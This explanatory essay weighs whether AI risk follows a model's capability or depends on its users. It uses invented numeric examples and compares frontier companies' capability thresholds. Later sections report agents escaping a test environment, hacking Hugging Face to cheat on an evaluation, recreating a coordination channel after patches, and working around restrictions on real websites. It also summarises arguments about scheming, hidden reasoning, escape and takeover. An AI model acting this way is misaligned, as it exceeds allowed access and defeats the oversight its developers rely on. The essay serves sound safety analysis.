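# Does AI risk depend on the model alone, or on the model and its user together?

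## What it means for risk to depend on the user

Much of the practical work in AI safety is testing. Evaluators give a model questions or tasks, score the results, and pass the scores to developers and regulators, who use them to decide whether to release the model and how strong its safeguards should be. Ordinary users usually take no part in these tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) places studies of real-world impact, which typically involve human subjects, outside capability evaluation.

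This way of working fits the capability-centred view, which holds that, for practical purposes, a model's capability determines its risk. The user-centred view holds that risk depends on how a model's capability relates to the characteristics of the person using it. A model that can find holes in corporate networks adds little to what a professional intruder can already do, but it may add a lot to what an amateur can do. It doesn't turn someone with no wish to break in into an intruder. Similarly, a suggestion to fast for two days is harmless to most readers but dangerous to someone who takes insulin.

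Almost no one would deny examples like these, but people disagree about how much they matter. They can't make progress on that disagreement until they define "risk depends on the user". The phrase has at least three meanings, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

### The terms

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on safety, define it this way. The standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable (*The Conscience Fallacy*, 2026). A safe system can therefore carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

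Capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and tries. Testers will underestimate it if they prompt the model poorly or if the model deliberately underperforms. Developers define their capability thresholds, the levels at which they require stronger safeguards, in terms of this full ability.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. They start from item response theory, a statistical method for analysing tests, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

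P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets its steepness. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ))

A model is likely to succeed only when its propensity lies between a lower and an upper limit. For example, suppose a model that prefers red must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would. Across six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

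Agents with similar capability scores can differ widely in safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone for their user. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks, at 53.0% and 52.8%. At safety-critical moments, counting only the cases in which the agent took a relevant action, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

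Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against what its developers or users intend, or against users' interests. Bengio and colleagues class misalignment as a propensity, and say the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These intentions can conflict with one another and with users' interests. For example, a model that flatters someone who wants flattery follows that person's wishes but may damage their interests. A model can also be dangerous without being misaligned. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user.

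User characteristics are the skill, intent, vulnerability and circumstances of the person using the model, and their ability to check its output. Vulnerability here means anything about a person's health, finances, age or situation that makes harm more likely or more severe. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI already lists sources of systemic risk beyond a model's capabilities and propensities, including the number of end-users, the level of human oversight, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

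### Where the user stands

A user can wield the model, be harmed by it, or oversee it.

The user here is someone who wants to do harm, usually to other people. CSIS describes the expertise, money, materials and access this person needs as rungs on a ladder, leading up to a gate where a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible. A novice starts with few of these, while a state programme starts with most of them. A model can provide some but not others; for example, it can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges. The same model therefore creates very different risks depending on who uses it.

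The user who may be harmed has no ill intent and typically wants advice, company or information. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) calls safety for such users "User Welfare Safety" and defines it as the degree to which a model's advice is safe for an individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. This differs from notions of safety that assess risks common to all users. Under this definition, how safe an answer is depends on who acts on it.

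The user who oversees the model is supposed to catch its errors and bad actions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, says that for harm to occur, the model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. The model's propensity to act harmfully mainly affects whether it makes the attempt, while its capability and the quality of the oversight affect whether the attempt succeeds. Anthropic judged serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed their work closely, and more likely if models did significant technical work with little oversight. The assessment does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, which an overseer also has to catch in ordinary work.

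*Risk Areas*, a companion page to a technical report on the safety of advanced AI, sorts dangers by their source. In misuse the adversary is the user, in misalignment it is the AI, and in mistakes there is no adversary. Sorting by the user's position instead shows that the same characteristic can raise or lower risk. Skill makes a malicious user more dangerous, but it makes an overseer better at preventing harm. So nobody can label a type of user "high-risk" without saying what that user is doing. One person may also hold two roles at once, like a shopkeeper who checks an AI's tax advice and pays the fine if they miss an error.

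### Risk as a function of model and user

Let c be a model's capability and u its user's characteristics. Then r(c, u) is the risk of harm to anyone when a person with characteristics u uses a model with capability c. In the examples below, the severity of the harm is fixed, so r is the probability of that harm.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026), a paper on humanlike chatbots, similarly defines risk as the probability of reaching a harmful condition given the user's profile, the stage of the relationship and the system's response. This definition adds history to r, because a series of individually acceptable replies can still move a particular person towards harm.

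r(c, u) has no separate variable for propensity, so comparing different values of c assumes that propensity stays the same. To compare two whole models, A and B, we can replace c with the model's name, which stands for everything about the model, including its propensities.

In its weakest sense, "risk depends on the user" means that the same model's risk differs between users, so r(c, u₁) ≠ r(c, u₂). *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play AI companions, found that psychologically vulnerable groups had more volatile emotions and lower emotion scores than a healthy group during use, and that the differences persisted afterwards. The lower scores alone don't prove harm, since vulnerable people would probably score lower without a companion too. But the study concludes that the same companion can produce different levels and forms of risk in different users. Even so, a single safety score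 per model might still rank the models correctly for every user, and a developer could add a correction for each type of user, much as a car insurer charges young drivers more whatever they drive.

A stronger claim is that model and user interact, so that moving from one model to another changes risk by a different amount for different users. In symbols, r(c₂, u₁) − r(c₁, u₁) differs from r(c₂, u₂) − r(c₁, u₂). A single score for each model may still rank the models correctly, but it can't show how much more dangerous the new one is, because that depends on the user. A safeguard may therefore be justified for one group of users but not for another.

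The strongest of these claims is rank reversal, in which model A is safer than model B for one kind of user but less safe for another. If that happens, no single score per model can rank the two correctly for both kinds of user, however well evaluators measure it. To rank the models overall, someone has to decide which users to count and how much weight to give each kind.

### An interaction that depends on the scale

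The following figures are invented. A stronger model replaces a weaker one, and people who try to carry out some harmful task succeed at these rates:

| Invented example | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| Experts | 20% | 23% | 3 points | 1.15 |

The effect of the stronger model depends strongly on the user when measured as a ratio, but not when measured as a difference. Each group gains 3 percentage points, but novices succeed four times as often as before and experts only 1.15 times as often. Both results are correct because they measure different things. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the standard formulas for the interaction. On the additive scale it is 0.23 − 0.04 − 0.20 + 0.01, which is exactly zero and means no interaction. On the multiplicative scale it is (0.23 × 0.01) / (0.04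 × 0.20), or about 0.29, where 1 would mean no interaction.

This does not depend on the numbers chosen. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales. Suppose the rate is p₀₀ with the weaker model and a novice, p₁₀ with the stronger model and a novice, and p₀₁ with the weaker model and an expert. If there were no interaction on either scale, the rate with the stronger model and an expert would have to equal both p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀ and p₁₀ × p₀₁ / p₀₀. Setting these equal gives (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, so either the model or the user makes no difference. The statement "We found an interaction between model and user" is therefore almost uninformative until the researcher names the scale.

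Whether to compare risks by difference or by ratio depends on the purpose. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders in children, reports general agreement that differences suit public health purposes, but prefers ratios for its own question, about a mechanism that works in successive stages. The same reasoning applies to AI. A regulator who wants to know how many additional attacks to expect should take the difference in success rates and multiply it by the number of people in each group. If 10,000 novices and 100 experts make the attempt (invented numbers again), the stronger model adds 300 successes among the novices and 3 among the experts. A researcher who wants to know whether the model removes an obstacle that only novices face may learn more from the ratio.

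Published ratios also need to be read alongside the starting success rate. CSIS cites an experiment in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That ratio would raise a 1% success rate to about 4.5%, and a 20% success rate to about 54%.

The meaning of "risk depends on the user" also depends on whether we imagine changing only the model or the user too. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of interaction. In the first, one treatment has different effects in different groups, as when churchgoing affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently. In the second, someone applies two treatments and asks whether their joint effect differs from their separate effects. A user's age or illness is like birthplace,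 a trait that defines a group. A user's ability to check the model's output can be a treatment, because an employer can train reviewers, and the useful question is then what a safer model and better training achieve together.

### A reversal that does not

A reversal in rank does not depend on the choice of scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on how genes and environments combine, describes the case where a genetic factor raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Any rescaling that keeps larger values larger leaves the directions of these effects unchanged. Likewise, if model B is more dangerous than model A for one group of users and less dangerous for another, the reversal remains whether we compare their risks by subtracting or dividing.

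Suppose, in a second invented example, that model A harms 2% of robust users and 4% of vulnerable ones, while model B harms 1% and 8%. Robust users are better off with B and vulnerable users with A. Which model is safer overall depends on the share of users who are vulnerable, v. Model A harms (2 + 2v)% of all users and model B harms (1 + 7v)%. These are equal when v = 0.2, so B is safer overall only if fewer than 20% of users are vulnerable.

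| Share of users who are vulnerable | Harmed by A | Harmed by B | Safer on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 1.7% | B |
| 20% | 2.4% | 2.4% | neither |
| 30% | 2.6% | 3.1% | A |

Neither model changes from one row to the next. A company could test B on the general public, find it safer, and then sell it to a counselling service, where the finding no longer holds.

Reversals should be harder to produce than interactions. If more capability meant more risk for every user, two models that differed only in capability would rank in the same order of risk for everyone. A reversal needs either a capability that protects some users while endangering others, or a difference in propensity. The hill-shaped curve of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggests how propensity could cause one: an amount of reassurance that is right for a robust person could be far too much for someone in a fragile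 state. Reversals therefore seem more likely where the user is the one at risk than in misuse, where added capability mostly increases risk.

### Getting back to one number

A developer needs more than a table of risks by user type to decide whether to release a model. There are two obvious ways to reduce r(c, u) to a single figure.

One is to average over the people who use the model, weighting each type by its share w(u):

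average risk = Σ w(u) × r(c, u)

The other is to take the user for whom the risk is highest:

worst-user risk = max over u of r(c, u)

In the invented reversal, where 10% of users are vulnerable, B has the lower average risk (1.7% against 2.2%), but A has the lower risk for the worst-off users (4% against 8%). Which one counts as safer depends on whether we judge by the average or by the worst-off user, and that choice is partly moral. Among 1,000 such users, replacing A with B would spare nine robust people and harm four additional vulnerable people.

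Averaging risk across users is the natural rule for anyone who wants the least total harm, but it requires knowing who the users are. Bulbulia remarks that an average treatment effect "has no meaning without a population", and a model's users can change month by month while the model stays the same. The problem is acute for misuse, because the average changes in proportion to the share of users who would attempt something catastrophic, and that share is tiny and poorly known.

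*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety work has to bound the worst case, whereas mainstream AI research optimises average performance. Bounding the worst case across users does not require knowing how common each type of user is. But the worst conceivable user may be an expert who would succeed nine times in ten without AI, which would put the worst-case risk near 90% for every model. Marginal risk is a better measure for misuse. Bengio and colleagues define it as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The worst case is then the user whose risk the model increases most, who need not be the most dangerous user.

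Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, offers a compromise between the two rules. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes training methods that use it to penalise the worst few per cent of outcomes instead of the mean or the single worst case. The same measure can be applied to users by averaging risk over the most endangered fraction of them. In the invented reversal where 10% of users are vulnerable, the worst-off fifth face an average risk of 3% from A and 4.5% from B, so A is safer. If the fraction is widened to half of all users, the models tie at 2.4%, and beyond that B is safer. People must still judge whom to protect, but the method turns that judgement into a number they can debate.

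Measuring risk for the worst user also brings the two views closer together. With the user fixed, risk varies only with the model, so a single score per model makes sense. Capability testing already does something like this. The *Code of Practice* requires evaluators to match the skill with which relevant misuse actors could draw out a model's abilities, so the score reflects a capable attacker. But the worst user is a different person in each role. For misuse, it is someone able and malicious. For harmful advice, it may be someone ill, isolated or in debt, and for oversight, someone who approves everything unread. A test built around a skilled attacker does not obviously measure the risk in the other two roles.

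### Not only the user

On the user-centred view, risk depends on both the model and the user. As *The Conscience Fallacy* puts it, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, safety is a property of the whole system, and risk arises from the model together with the people who deploy and use it. This view is easy to confuse with a cruder one, expressed in the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. On the cruder view, r(c, u) depends on u alone, so replacing one model with another never changes anyone's risk. The invented novices contradict this, because their success rate rises from 1% to 4% when only the model changes.

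A plausible capability-centred view accepts that users differ, but holds that these differences are small compared with differences between models, or that they shrink as models improve and need less from the people who run them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS observes that the models carried out much of this on their own. Humans may have supplied the underlying objectives, but no malicious user was directing the intrusion, and it is hard to see what a user's skill would have added.

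## The case that risk follows the model's capability

Researchers were planning for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face before any model could have carried one out. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues from several AI companies, universities and policy institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it turns out to be misaligned. An evaluator can then suppose that a malicious user exists and ask what the model would let that person do, without finding out how many such users there are or what they are like. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted tests of whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm, so they didn't think capability was all that mattered.

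Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest reason for starting with capability. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so, which it calls a critical capability level. The company reasons that a model below every such level poses an acceptable risk because it couldn't contribute substantially to severe harm. In the notation used earlier, r(c, u) stays acceptable for every u as long as c is below the threshold. If this is right, a developer can judge the risk of a weak model acceptable without studying its users.

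This makes capability necessary for severe harm, but not sufficient. For a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind also weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can already do and how often such harm has happened before. It could therefore reach different conclusions about two equally capable models.

The reasoning also covers only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model far too limited to cause harm on that scale can still give dangerous advice, such as telling someone on insulin to fast for two days.

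### The thresholds in late 2026

Most developers that publish safety policies have adopted capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which tests frontier models. METR counted eight developers whose policies also set conditions for halting development.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, another covers new ones, and a third covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The fourth covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and is why Anthropic heads the list "Capability or usage threshold". A model needs only a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge to cross it, but people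 must also rely on the model heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model on an isolated computer wouldn't cross it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. At "High" the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model, and at "Critical" it needs them during development as well. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework and said the company needed something broader. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at Critical for the first time. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown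 flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. It added "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones and should catch significant risks that appear earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the model against both.

### Why misalignment risk may rise with capability

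Thresholds for weapons mostly concern what a model lets somebody do, but there is a separate argument about what the model might do against its developers' wishes. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, breaks that argument into three mechanisms in its essay *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*

One argument is that a more capable model is more likely to be badly misaligned to begin with, which for Redwood Research means that it strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Developers may neither notice such scheming nor train it out if a model can do a lot of reasoning without writing its steps down, and Redwood Research expects this hidden reasoning to grow as models improve. It also expects progress to come increasingly from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely, and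 from designs in which a model passes information to itself in a form people can't read. These are forecasts about how companies will build models, and Redwood Research thinks the risk is substantially lower if models keep reasoning in readable text.

Capability also raises risk by changing how people use models. People now check a model's output and limit what it can access, especially where mistakes would be serious, and they keep it away from high-stakes work mostly because it isn't good enough to be worth the trouble. As models improve, people will give them more work and more access, and supervise them less, because doing so will be productive.

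The last is the ability to succeed. Undermining human control is hard, and Redwood Research distinguishes several stages of it. A model in ordinary use might slowly sabotage its company's computer security. A more capable one might escape the company's control. Taking over the world would take even more capability, because the model would have to outcompete humanity even if its developer had been completely reckless.

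Redwood Research guesses that AI systems that make AI research three times faster would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, if their developer made no special effort against hidden misalignment. Its guess rises to 5% for systems that make research ten times faster, and to 25% for those just able to automate it fully. It calls these figures very uncertain, and their pattern is probably more informative than their values. Between the first two cases, research speed rises a little over threefold while risk rises twentyfold. Something like this should happen if more capable models are more likely to be misaligned, to have the opportunity to take over and to succeed, because those probabilities multiply.

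Of the three factors, only the ability to succeed is strictly a matter of capability. The likelihood of misalignment is a matter of propensity. Heavier use depends on human decisions, and a cautious employer could break the link between capability and use by withholding access. A defender of the capability-centred view can reply that these decisions are predictable, since firms will hand over work once a model can do it. The view claims only that capability predicts risk in practice, and that would then still be true.

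OpenAI's tests suggest that propensity doesn't have to get worse as capability grows. OpenAI gave Astra and its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks along with a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without production safeguards, Sol attacked in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had worked specifically on making Astra respect such limits. These results are weaker evidence about the scheming that worries Redwood Research, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well in a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

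### A billion users

When a model has enough users, very rare kinds of people are bound to be among them. Suppose that one person in ten million would use a model to attempt a catastrophe. Among a billion users there would be about 100 such people. In general, if N people use a model and a fraction p of them have some trait, the expected number with the trait is Np, and the chance that there is at least one is

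1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If N is the number of users and p is the share of people with the trait, then when Np = 100, at least one user almost certainly has it. With a billion users, the probability is still 63% for a trait found in one person in a billion. A developer that releases a model widely should therefore assume that the most dangerous potential user will use it, and ask what the model would enable that person to do.

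Anthropic applies the worst-user rule to marginal risk in its recommendations for its most demanding threshold. Once AI can automate research in key fields, a developer should argue convincingly that "No user or team of users", including those backed by leading states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The same reasoning makes an average refusal rate less reassuring than it looks, because safeguards have to stop users who keep trying. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty times against Astra would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.915^20) of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring that might stop a persistent user well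 before the twentieth try.

The argument's weak point is that it is based on the number of people who would try to cause harm, not the number who would succeed. If s is the chance that such a person succeeds, the expected number of successes is N × p × s, and s depends on both the person and the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users intend a certain harm, that it also requires a skill one person in a thousand has, and that skill and intent are unrelated. The expected number of users with both is then 0.1, and the chance that there is at least one is about 10%. If a better model supplies the skill, all 100 could cause the harm, which is a thousandfold increase with the same users.

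Both sides can use this example. Counting malicious users without considering their skill overstated the danger from the weaker model by a factor of a thousand, which supports the user-centred view. But the model determined how much skill the user needed, and a good enough model would require almost none. Trials with novices can help show how close today's models are to that point.

Skill and intent may well also be related. People who spend years learning a dangerous subject could be less inclined than others to misuse it, or a few of them could have chosen it for that purpose. The argument also depends on wide release. Among 10,000 vetted testers, the expected number of people with a one-in-ten-million trait is 0.001. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, which lowers the risk of misuse without changing what the model can do.

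### Harm that no user sought

Malicious users are only part of the risk if a model can do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI said it had to guard against people using Astra to attack others and also against Astra taking unauthorised actions "in the absence of a malicious user".

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case of the second kind. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face". The company had reduced the safeguards to test the full extent of the models' hacking ability, and what the agents took from Hugging Face helped them cheat on the test.

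Other disclosures followed. The magazine *Information Age* reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions that its model Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

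None of these accounts involves a malicious user, so risk can't depend on users' intentions alone. It is less clear that the incidents show that capability determines risk, because people could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating weeks earlier. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days agents had recreated the channel. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the intrusion depended on the safeguards in place as well as on the models' capability.

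So an autonomous model has no user directing it, but people still oversee it. In the Hugging Face case, the overseers were the developer's own staff. Defenders of the capability view can reply that oversight gets harder as models improve, and that beyond some point differences between overseers will stop mattering. The incidents show that agents will cross boundaries without anyone telling them to. They don't establish how bad the harm can get when nobody seeks it, or whether differences between overseers will stop mattering, which depends on how well people can check such systems.

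### Thresholds that name a user

Anyone who reads the frameworks closely will notice an awkward fact for the capability-centred view. Several of the thresholds mention a person.

| Threshold | Whose abilities count |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | "an expert", or nobody if the model can do the work through connected equipment |
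| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | nobody, or someone who supplies only "a high level desired goal" |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | "a well-resourced team" |

CSIS draws the user-centred conclusion and wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

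"Enables a novice" has no meaning without a user, since it describes r(c, u) at one particular value of u. But the novice is the same for every model, much as every car in a crash test carries the same dummy, so the evaluator doesn't need to know who will actually use the model. The capability-centred view is a claim about what is enough in practice, so relying on a reference user weakens it only slightly.

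How much an assessment loses by using a reference user depends on how well that user represents everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic each use more than one, presumably because a model may help one sort of person a great deal and another hardly at all. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and recovered 16 viable ones from nearly 300 that they had synthesised and tested. The experiment took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so it is evidence of what a well-equipped team can achieve but provides little evidence about novices. Comparing OpenAI's two biological thresholds cannot isolate the effect of expertise either, because OpenAI pairs the novice with known threats and the expert with new ones.

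Evaluators also can't find the right reference user by studying the model, because the choice is a judgement about people. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, and it wants teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". The company has revised such judgements before. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it changed the threshold for new weapons to track the threat better (Anthropic, 2026).

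Companies that assess risk with a reference user also have to choose a point of comparison, and they choose different ones. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic asks whether, without the model, its reference team would have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists, and suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps a model's score from changing whenever a competitor releases something. Google DeepMind considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so its answer can change even if its own model doesn't.

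Developers decide whether a model needs strong safeguards by checking whether it has crossed a threshold. They then consider its real users, rather than reference ones, to decide how strictly to apply those safeguards. For example, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and Google has a trusted-access programme.

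### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider setting the limit on risk itself. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much. It might require, for example, that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to do a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

Other industries set limits on the probability of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Some limits depend on who is exposed. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools,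 hospitals and prisons. A threshold based only on what a model can do cannot vary with who is exposed.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to rely on, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and capabilities are easier to measure. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then model the pathways to harm to work out which capabilities would exceed that limit, and then rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold. On this account, capability is only a proxy for risk, though a better one than the amount of computation used in training.

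Working backwards from a tolerable level of risk to a limit on capability requires facts about users. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a regulator will tolerate T additional successful attacks a year and that n people a year attempt one. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most T/n. If T is 0.01 and n is 100, the limit is 0.01 percentage points. If n grows to 1,000, the limit falls to 0.001 percentage points. A model that just met the old limit would now produce ten times the tolerated risk, even though its test scores haven't changed.

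Since 2024 the practical advantage of capability thresholds has shrunk. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it rewrote its policy, and it now publishes Risk Reports that estimate overall risk by considering capabilities, routes to harm and safeguards together. For the industry, it recommends strong arguments that a model is safe rather than fixed safety levels.

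*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, similarly says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Google DeepMind already draws on a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level.

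All three companies still use capability thresholds, but a threshold now mostly determines when a developer has to start arguing that its model is safe. That case has to cover the model's propensities, its safeguards and the people who might misuse it, and much of the argument depends on judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the lower thresholds but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

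## The case that risk depends on who is using the model

Safety engineers have traditionally assessed a machine in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. It contrasts this with the upstream safety of frontier AI, which typically concerns matters beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Capability thresholds are upstream. People who hold the user-centred view think upstream tests leave out much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. Some of their reasons support much stronger conclusions than others.

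### The context a model lacks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. One of their examples is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails.

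Biology raises the same difficulty, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about synthetic biology in general. Propaganda does too, because a propagandist could ask a truthful model for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

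A simple inequality shows what the missing context costs. Many people send a model the same request, and a share p of them mean harm. Helping an honest user does good worth B, and helping a malicious one does harm worth H. If nothing in the request separates the two groups, helping is the better policy only when

(1 − p) × B > p × H

For emails, p is tiny and B is substantial, so refusing would be a bad policy even though some of the emails will hurt people. For sexual abuse images of children, B is zero, so a model should always refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as an exception to their rule, along with memorised copyrighted text. They also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, because this takes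 far less away from honest users than blocking all emails would.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts, since an investigator who looks back over hundreds of requests has much more information than a model answering one.

Their argument holds up better for a model that returns text to a person who does the rest than for an AI agent. An agent that builds the fake page, sends the email and takes over the account has the context that the phishing example leaves out. But even an agent may be unable to tell whether a company hired its user to test a network or the user is breaking in, and an attacker can split a job into innocent-looking pieces. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that some safety measures belong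 at the level of the system or its deployment, but objects to blanket statements that exclude the model. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that aligning models is useless.

### Testing what happens to people

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to study how context affects risk. It came from Google DeepMind, whose safety framework now starts from capability. The paper divides evaluation into three layers: what a system can do and produce, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment.

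With misinformation, for example, a capability test measures how often a system makes false statements. An experiment with users can measure whether people believe them, which may depend on who the users are and how the product labels its output. A study of systemic effects can examine whether fact-checkers and other trusted institutions can limit the damage. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". Their reasoning comes from safety engineering, where analysts once examined each component for failures and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. That approach fails when people and software can interact in many ways.

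Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic effects. Even subjects that seemed well covered had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with stereotypes linking men and women to particular occupations.

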